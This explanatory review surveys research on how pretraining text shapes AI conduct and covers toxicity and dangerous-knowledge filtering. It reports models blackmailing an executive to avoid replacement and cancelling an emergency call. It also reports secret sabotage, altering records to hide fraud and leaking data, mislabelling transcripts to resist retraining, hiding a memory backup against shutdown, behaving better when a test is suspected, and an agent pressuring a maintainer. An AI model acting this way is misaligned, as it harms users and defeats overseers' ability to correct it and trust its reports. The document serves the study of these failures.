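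Pretraining data contains far more than science fiction. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models can learn from it the many schemes people devise to deceive others and gain power. Threatening to reveal an affair is a stock plot in crime novels and soap operas, whereas the most famous dangerous AIs, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films, kill people. Claude could have learned the motive of avoiding shutdown from stories about machines and the use of blackmail from stories about humans.

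The instructions could also have supplied much of the motive. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model reasons that it must serve American interests, that decommissioning would prevent this, and that it should therefore use the affair, which it calls "an ethical gray area". The argument is bad, but it is closer to the reasoning of an overzealous official than to that of a machine that hates people, and it starts from a goal that the researchers assigned. The instructions can't fully explain the blackmail, though, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values.

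Researchers could separate these sources by rewriting the plot so that a human secretary is about to lose the job, and having a base model continue it. Fiction about AI would explain very little if the secretary blackmailed the boss as often as the AI did, but that explanation would look considerably stronger if the AI resorted to blackmail much more often.

Differences between models are another problem for Anthropic's explanation. In the server-room scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call for help in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did so in 7% and GPT-4.1 in 54%. All of these models were presumably trained on plenty of text about HAL and Skynet. Anthropic's explanation could still be right if later training suppressed the behaviour in only some of them, but then the stories wouldn't explain which models misbehave.

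There is fairly good evidence that Claude's behaviour came largely from pretraining and that safety training failed to correct it, but much weaker evidence that fiction about AI was the main source. Researchers can test the role of fiction directly only by varying the text about AI during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did.

### Was the model only playing a part?

*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* argues that scenarios like the blackmail simulation copy the set-ups of well-known films, so the researchers are in effect asking a text predictor to finish a familiar story. A model trained on detective novels would write murder mysteries with the right prompt, and nobody would think it wanted to kill. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more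 about people than about language models.

The 2025 study acknowledged part of this. Its prompts put a lot of important information close together, which it said may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. Real inboxes are mostly meeting invitations and newsletters. When an inbox contains a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair, a reader can easily guess what happens next.

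Anthropic now agrees with much of this. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it in line with its pretraining. They differ from the critics mainly over the implications. The critics conclude that the threats reveal no desire to survive, and they may well be right. But an agent with access to email can send the threat whether or not it desires anything, and The Next Web points out that knowing it was role-play would not help the victim.

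Willison quotes the study's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. This is also hard to explain as role-play, because a model that knew it was role-playing should have shown the opposite pattern. But the finding is only a correlation, and a character in a story would also say that the situation was real. Deep immersion in the story could have led the model both to say this and to blackmail.

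Futurism complains instead that Anthropic is blaming humanity's writing for the conduct of its own product. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic selected the pretraining text and designed the safety training. By the company's own account, stories about evil AI led to blackmail only because that safety training had a gap.

### What later Claude models score

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a blackmail rate of 0% on the test. This is a large improvement on the earlier 96%, but some of the scores are more reliable than others.

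Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on situations designed to resemble the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% without such training, so its score is better evidence of a general change in behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result covers only their current set of tests.

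A model can also behave well because it recognises the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity representing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, though some of the increase may be a side effect of altering its internal activity. Developers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. The Jerusalem Post reports that another technique, which translates a model's internal activity into readable text, sometimes showed that Claude recognised simulated blackmail tests.

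The test's fame adds to the problem. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so that the study couldn't be in the pretraining data. Later models may have been trained on many texts about Summit Bridge and Kyle Johnson, just as Llama 3.1 had evidently been trained on texts about Sydney. The later models could have learned that AIs blackmail Johnson, or that anyone who mentions him is running a test.

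### The summer 2026 follow-up

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. They wrote scenarios, had an AI system play the people involved, and revised the scenarios until they found serious misbehaviour. They then ran three of these scenarios 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models.

| Behaviour | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a research project | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, 0 of 20 |
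| Altering company records to hide possible fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0 of 20 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 0 of 20 |

Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they give only a rough idea of its rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 11 of its 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. A model that misbehaved 14% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 runs. The comparison between models is also biased, because the researchers had revised the sabotage scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might fail just as often in a version tailored to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model.

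Open interference was much more common than secret sabotage. In the same research scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11, but both reported it to the team. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in two.

In a fourth experiment, models labelled transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, usually because it objected to surveillance or to causing AI systems distress. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. This fell to 3.3% when the prompt reversed the consequence. Each rate comes from 90 answers. Only the stated consequence differed between the two prompts, so it must have caused most of the errors. The four models from other developers gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of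 the time under the first prompt, but all the refusals were by a Claude model and concerned things that Claude models tend to care about.

Stories about evil AI are a poor explanation for most of this behaviour. A model that alters records for a dishonest boss is too obedient, which is rarely the problem with robots in films. The Claude models that gave wrong labels were defending refusals they considered right. Anthropic's values training may have contributed to this, because a model with firmer principles has more reason to overrule people who seem to be violating them. An extra case, involving Gemini 3.1 Pro, does resemble science fiction. When its operator ordered a shutdown, the model backed up its memory files and later hid a copy.

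Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident that comes closer to blackmail. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The agent was not facing replacement, and nobody had written a scenario for it. If the behaviour came from pretraining, ordinary quarrels between programmers are at least as likely a source as films about killer machines.

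## What changes when text about AI is removed from pretraining or added to it?

Researchers can test whether stories about killer machines affect a model by removing them from its pretraining data, or adding more, and seeing what changes. Such experiments test the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that a model trained on text about AIs misbehaving learns to predict that it will misbehave too, and so does. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that learning to predict essays about the bad goals of powerful models makes a model more likely to adopt bad goals. In the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical".

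This claim is narrower than the general argument about web text because it concerns what the text says about AI rather than how abusive it is. If it is right, a polite essay by a safety researcher worried about AI could do more harm than a page of insults.

### How a model can act on something it has only read

Suppose that news articles in the pretraining text mention a chatbot called Pangolin that always answers in German. If a developer later tells the model that it is Pangolin and a user asks in English about the weather, the model may reply "Es ist sonnig". Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses a fact that is stored in its weights and does not appear in the conversation. If the articles had said that AI assistants resist being shut down, a model told that it is an AI assistant might resist shutdown for the same reason.

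AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained one model on invented articles saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on invented articles saying that it never does. The first model cheated more. An accidental case appears in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, quoted in a comment on TurnTrout's post. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that Anthropic had invented for a published experiment, as if the company had been involved in its training.

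AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about dangerous AI, so it has a stake in whether such writing does harm. It doubts that the effect matters much in practice. Claude was fine-tuned on the invented articles in a concentrated burst, and every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. A single scenario is also a tiny part of a model's training data. A 5,000-token essay is one part in 100 million of a 500-billion-token corpus.

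Another objection is that a model can learn bad behaviour without stories about AI. In a comment on Turner's post, Bronson Schoen discussed an attempt to find which training texts most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep functioning. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, but the second was about a man facing a snake while close to dying of thirst. People's wish to stay alive appears throughout human writing, so removing HAL would leave plenty of other examples. Turner replied to a similar objection that knowing about deception is different from being inclined to deceive, and that only an experiment could show how much the AI stories add.

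### Four models that read different things about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, which Tice and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, reports that experiment. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four were trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, and then, in a second stage that developers call midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents mixed with multiple-choice questions.

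The first model was trained on the ordinary text. For the second, a blocklist removed documents that seemed to be about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult situations. The AIs chose the bad course of action in the third model's documents and the good one, often after considering the alternative, in the fourth's.

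The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. One asks an AI that is designing its successor whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety, basing some on *AI 2027*. For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind. These included news reports, lectures and film plots in which an AI faces a similar choice. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the added text.

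The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded which option it assigned the higher probability, using four wordings of each question and both orders of the answers. They then gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. For the last two columns, the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

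| Pretraining text | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matching | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad-AI text added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good-AI text added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it worked almost as well on the held-out questions. Filtering also helped, but much less. Adding text about badly behaved AI raised the rate by six points on questions that matched the documents and had no effect on the others.

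Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models but did not close it. Across four prompts and both sets of questions, the filtered model chose the bad option 4 to 13 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. When the good-AI model had no prompt describing its character, it chose the bad option slightly more often after post-training, going from 9% to 13% on the matching questions. Tice and colleagues suggest this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with toxic requests and misuse, while their documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power.

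The paper also reports scores for two general-purpose models that the Allen Institute for AI trained without these documents. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the bad option on 8% of the matching questions and OLMo 3 7B on 13%. Both are about the same size as the experimental models but considerably more capable. So a model can score about as well as the good-AI model without these documents, and web text and model size alone don't explain the unfiltered model's 34%.

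### Why did more bad examples lead to better behaviour?

After post-training, the model given extra text about AI behaving badly chose the bad option 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A simple version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts that the extra text would raise this rate.

Tice and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that a model which has seen plenty of undesirable text forms a clearer representation of it, so that later training can suppress it more precisely. A teacher can more easily tell pupils to avoid a mistake that they already recognise. This explanation is plausible, but the effect depends on when the model reads the documents. The researchers trained further models that read the synthetic text only in midtraining, which is the last tenth or so of training. Others read it only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of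 which were synthetic. These are the results for the matching questions:

| When the model read the text | Bad-AI text, base model | Bad-AI text, after post-training | Good-AI text, base model | Good-AI text, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| Extra tokens at the end | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

Bad-AI text added only in midtraining did make the finished assistants eight or nine points worse than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues reported a similar result in the first version of the study, in December 2025, which also added the synthetic text only in midtraining. In that version, without a prompt describing the model's character, the bad-AI model chose the bad option 60% of the time after post-training and the ordinary model 46%.

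The models trained on the text throughout had the same synthetic documents in midtraining as the second group, and about ten times as many before that. Yet the base model with the additional bad-AI text scored 51%, compared with 67% for the one without it, so something other than the amount of text must be involved. The first model's score fell substantially early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad-AI text at the same rate as before. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up and have no explanation.

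Developers can add good-AI text in midtraining with about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion, and they can try it on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining, which costs about $35,000 even for a model this small. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the lab behind the study says it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job".

Ability fell by a small but noticeable amount. Averaged over seven tests, the ordinary assistant scored 49%, the one trained on good-AI text throughout scored 45%, and the two trained on it late scored 47%. The score on one science test fell from 85% to 74%. Good behaviour itself probably didn't cause the decline, because the model trained on bad-AI text throughout also fell, to 46%. A large amount of narrow synthetic text, or a different ordering of the data, could explain both drops.

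### Was the ordinary model just guessing?

Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the bad one half the time. The ordinary base model picked it 45% of the time, which is close to that. This could mean that the model is disposed to behave badly in nearly half of these situations, or that it has hardly any preference between the options.

The second possibility also affects how to interpret the filter. Suppose a model guesses on some questions, and on the rest it chooses the bad option 20% of the time:

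rate = 0.5 × (share guessed) + 0.2 × (share not guessed)

The rate is about 45% if the model guesses on 83% of the questions and about 31% if it guesses on 37%. The ordinary and filtered models could therefore differ in this rate even if they had the same preferences on the questions where they weren't guessing.

A model that has read less about AI probably guesses at least as often on questions about AI as one that has read more. The filtered model scored about the same as the ordinary one on general tests, but its answers on a personality test were closer to chance, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. The average rates can't show whether a model is guessing or has a real preference. A better test would be to change the wording of each question and the order of its options, since a model with a real preference should still give the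 same answer.

Guessing can't explain the results of adding text late, because the scores of 74% and 1% are far from 50% in opposite directions. The contrast is nearly the same on the held-out questions, at 68% and under 1%. These models also started from the same pretrained model as the ordinary one, so they differ from it only in the text they were trained on at the end. These results are the study's best evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers as an AI.

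The researchers also checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The bad options are therefore easy to recognise, at least for a strong model.

### Does a better answer mean better conduct?

Tice and colleagues accept that their multiple-choice questions measure a model's inclinations, not whether it would actually deceive someone. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak to run a company's email or carry out a long plan. The good-AI documents also came very close to giving away the answers, with nearly 3,000 documents for each matching question. The held-out questions came from a different source, but they had the same format, the same author and many of the same themes.

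Two further experiments suggest that the good-AI model had learned something fairly specific. In one, the researchers replaced the targeted documents with ordinary fiction containing likeable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. All the models in this comparison started from the filtered text. About 880 million tokens of this fiction had much less effect than the targeted documents. This suggests that a friendly AI character isn't enough to make a story help much, though Anthropic had success with stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be because novels are mostly scenery and plot, or because their small models couldn't apply a lesson from everyday fiction to a dramatic dilemma.

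In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned all four assistants on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All of them developed emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Training on millions of documents about well-behaved AIs therefore did not reliably protect the good-AI model. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, that model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

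Ordinary fine-tuning was less of a problem. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that further training on coding and multiple-choice questions pulled the models back towards their pretraining behaviour, as Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory predicts. The effect disappeared when Tice's team repeated the test with far more data, and they wrote in a note on the first version that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

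### What else the blocklist removed

The filtered model's training data was missing much more than stories about evil AI. The researchers wanted the blocklist to catch all 230 examples of writing about misaligned or hostile AI in a hand-labelled sample, and they accepted many false alarms as long as it removed less than 10% of the corpus. It removed any document that contained a general AI term such as "transformer", so it presumably also removed some pages about electrical equipment. It also removed any document that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous", "kills" or "goals".

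The documents the filter flagged included a news story about the ethics of military AI that mentioned a robot for finding land mines, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. Much of the removed text was about science, software, ecology, the armed forces or government. The researchers replaced it by repeating documents that had passed the filter, so about 9% of the filtered model's pretraining text was repeated.

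The fall from 45% to 31% can't be credited to the removal of frightening stories alone, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI and a lot about weapons and war. A fairer comparison would include a model whose filter removed as much text on similar subjects but kept the AI stories, and another whose filter removed only the favourable AI stories.

Tice and colleagues also trained each of these models only once. Two training runs on the same data can give different results, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are partly random. The paper's margins of error reflect only variation across the eight versions of each question. The ordinary model also came from a separate run, because it reused a pretrained model from an earlier project. The researchers say that repeated runs would have cost too much and that other research has found training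 surprisingly stable from one run to the next. That is reasonable reassurance about the difference between 45% and 9%, but the six-point rise from adding bad-AI text is much less certain, especially since it disappeared on the held-out questions.

The researchers used the filter to answer a scientific question. They don't recommend it, and they consider a keyword list too crude for a commercial model. After post-training, a model with both filtering and good-AI text chose the bad option 7% of the time, compared with 9% for good-AI text alone. They judged this gain too small to justify the work of filtering a huge corpus or the risk of losing useful text.

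### Larger models and harder tests

Later studies have mostly added text to the training data of larger models. None of the studies described below repeated the experiment of removing AI text from pretraining, so the estimate of the filter's effect still comes from one pair of models.

The closest replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents, and another copy on the same number of their bad-AI documents. A third copy was trained on neither set. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, without any safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

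The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but their scores were closer together and all three chose the good option much more often. On more realistic conversational tests, the good-AI and bad-AI models usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of text. The good-AI model did better on a version of the blackmail test, while the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

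OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good conduct later. This would fit the 21% in Tice and colleagues' study, but not their results for text about bad AI added late in training. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effects of text added earlier in training might last longer.

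*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides some evidence for the point about timing. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on these comments from the start made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI, but a model trained on them only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late text works well, but their documents described situations very like the test, while these comments applied an assistant's values to all sorts of subjects. A model may be able to learn answers to a familiar kind of question late in training, but need longer to learn values that it can apply elsewhere.

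In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later examples can override what a model learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that follow a fair-allocation charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheaper crew. This model followed the charter 13% of the time, although it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

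A model that had read about profit-seeking AIs was also easy to redirect. It chose the profitable crew 92% of the time after the ambiguous examples, but only 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. If models are also this easy to redirect outside an invented world, a few careless examples in post-training may undo the good expectations they learn from added documents. But bad expectations learned from science fiction should be easy to undo too, and developers give their assistants far more than 164 examples of good conduct. The danger would then be greatest in situations that post-training does not cover. Reading about the right behaviour helped only moderately in such situations. For charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

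Text about chatbot users, rather than about AI's own conduct, can also change how a model behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on different sets of documents about the people who use chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks, but one described most users as wanting to help others and another described most users as wanting to exploit others. The copy trained on the documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game where players could send money and might get some back, that same copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

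These were fine-tuning experiments, so the documents had more influence than they would have had midway through pretraining. But the researchers trained each version three times, and the model's beliefs about users shifted even when hostile descriptions made up only 1% of the training text. Training on Tice and colleagues' bad-AI documents did not produce the same pattern. A developer who removed every story about a murderous computer could therefore still end up with an assistant that is suspicious of users, if the remaining text included enough reports of people using chatbots for fraud.

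## What should developers filter out, keep or add?

Developers change training data either to keep information such as how to make a weapon out of a model, or to change how the model tends to behave, for example to stop it insulting people. Deleting text works much better for information than for behaviour. If the combination of a particular safe is missing from the training data, the model can't derive it from other pages, but a model trained without any insults can still produce one because harmless pages contain all the necessary words.

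### Deleting toxic text

The most direct way to make a model less abusive is to delete abusive pages before pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They used Perspective to score documents from a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter, deleted everything above a chosen threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest. They then prompted each model with RealToxicityPrompts, and fine-tuned copies of it to recognise hate speech and to answer questions.

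| What the filter deleted | Text kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Score on a hate-speech test | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 84.2 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 83.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 82.8 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 81.9 | −2.0 |
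| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 75.6 | −2.7 |
| The least toxic text | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 85.7 | +1.7 |

The toxicity figures are close to GPT-2's in the original experiment, so they are probably also the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The strictest filter cut toxic output by 53% on non-toxic prompts and by 35% on toxic ones, which fits the earlier evidence that changing the training data helps less when the prompt is hostile.

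Filtering removed 39% of the text and left the model worse at recognising abuse, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a forum. The loss in question answering is harder to interpret, because the filtered models were also trained on less text of every kind. A model trained on a random 61% of C4 would have shown how much of the loss came from having less text.

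Quality filters didn't make the models less toxic. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering but raised toxic output on non-toxic prompts from 41.8% to 46.0%. Removing the highest-quality text also raised it, to 44.3%, so the cause is unclear and some of these differences may be noise. High-quality text isn't necessarily polite. In the Pile, another public corpus, books scored well for quality but contained more profanity and sexual material than the other sources.

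### Labelling it instead

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the toxic text and labelled it. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data, then put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. The model learned to predict sentences given their markers. To generate text, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

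Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the overall probability of a text, which is a mixture:

P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

Labelling training sentences as good or bad lets a model learn the two kinds separately and then imitate only one. Suppose 2% of sentences are bad, and slurs appear in 40% of those but in only 0.01% of the good ones. An ordinary model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will use a slur in about 0.8% of its sentences. A model that has learned equally well from the same sentences with labels will do so in only 0.01% when prompted with the "good" label.

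The real experiment used models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Over 4,096 samples written without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained on labelled text. Filtering also worked well, but the labelled model kept more of the ordinary model's ability on language tests. Labelling from the start beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with labels, even when the fine-tuning took up half the training.

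The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the output, so some of the improvement could come from avoiding words that this classifier flags. The model trained on the labelled data could still write abuse. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would elicit toxic text, the model's toxicity kept rising and showed no clear sign of levelling off. If the model's weights were public, anyone could start a prompt with the "bad" marker.

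### How toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They hoped that a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to make polite afterwards.

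Their reason is geometric. A network represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

Each v is a vector of length one. A concept's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Three concepts in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are evenly spread, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5.

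When the directions for two concepts overlap, it is hard to adjust one concept without affecting the other. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for illness, pushing the model's activity ten units away from toxicity also pushes it eight units away from illness, and the model may start to write badly about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves the activity only two units away from illness.

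Li and colleagues suspected that rare concepts become the most entangled with others, because training puts little pressure on a network to separate them from common ones. They tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it fell towards the average as they added more examples. In the larger models, they instead measured how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal activity. In the model trained on the most 4chan text, accuracy was about one percentage point higher on average, and classifiers were especially accurate in more parts of the network.

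The next table compares models trained with and without 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on RealToxicityPrompts, prediction error is measured on ordinary web pages, and steering is used to reduce toxicity.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
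| Training on better and worse answers | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was much more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The result for training on better and worse answers is the most useful for developers, because this training is a normal part of post-training and the two models ended with almost the same prediction error.

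The steering results support the geometric explanation less than they first seem to. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, strong steering should have raised its error less than the other model's, but the error rose more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) and similar error (2.85 and 2.88). At that level of error, the 4chan model still had a large advantage on ToxiGen, the collection of statements about minorities, scoring 8.2 against 19.8.

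Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say that they give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the 4chan models were trained on more text in total, and they did not train a comparison model with the same amount of polite forum chat. Steering also worked less well with 15% or more 4chan text than with 10%. Because C4 is unusually clean, the experiment shows that a model can be trained on too little toxic text, but an ordinary web crawl may already contain enough.

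### Rewriting the worst pages

A developer can also keep the subject of a harmful page and change how the page treats it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the unsafe ones. One image-gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the postcard shows and why the lynching happened. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short articles explaining what is wrong with such requests.

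The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave them all the same post-training, including practice at refusing. After this, nearly all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
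|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral explanations added as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference should be replicated before anyone relies on it, and keeping only the pages scored 0 is much stricter than any normal filter. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a perfectly clean corpus produces a safe assistant.

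The added text produced larger improvements. Pretraining can therefore affect how well good conduct holds up after later changes, an effect that a test straight after post-training would have missed. These results don't establish that moral explanations work better than refusals, because the researchers added the materials in a fixed order and never tested the explanations alone.

Labels helped here too. The researchers scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages and, when the model was writing, discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also reports benefits from starting early, at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

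All these rates measure how often models help with harmful requests. A model could refuse every such request and still become hostile to a user in a long conversation, as Sydney did.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has succeeded most clearly with specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to find suspect documents. In the strictest version, they deleted all of these, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the suspect documents from the final stage and restored those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

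The filtered models did far worse than the ordinary model on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, and about as well on other subjects. More importantly, the knowledge was hard to restore. A few hundred steps of further training can undo most safeguards added after pretraining, but the filtered models still lagged well behind the ordinary model after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, whereas it quickly weakened the safeguards the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

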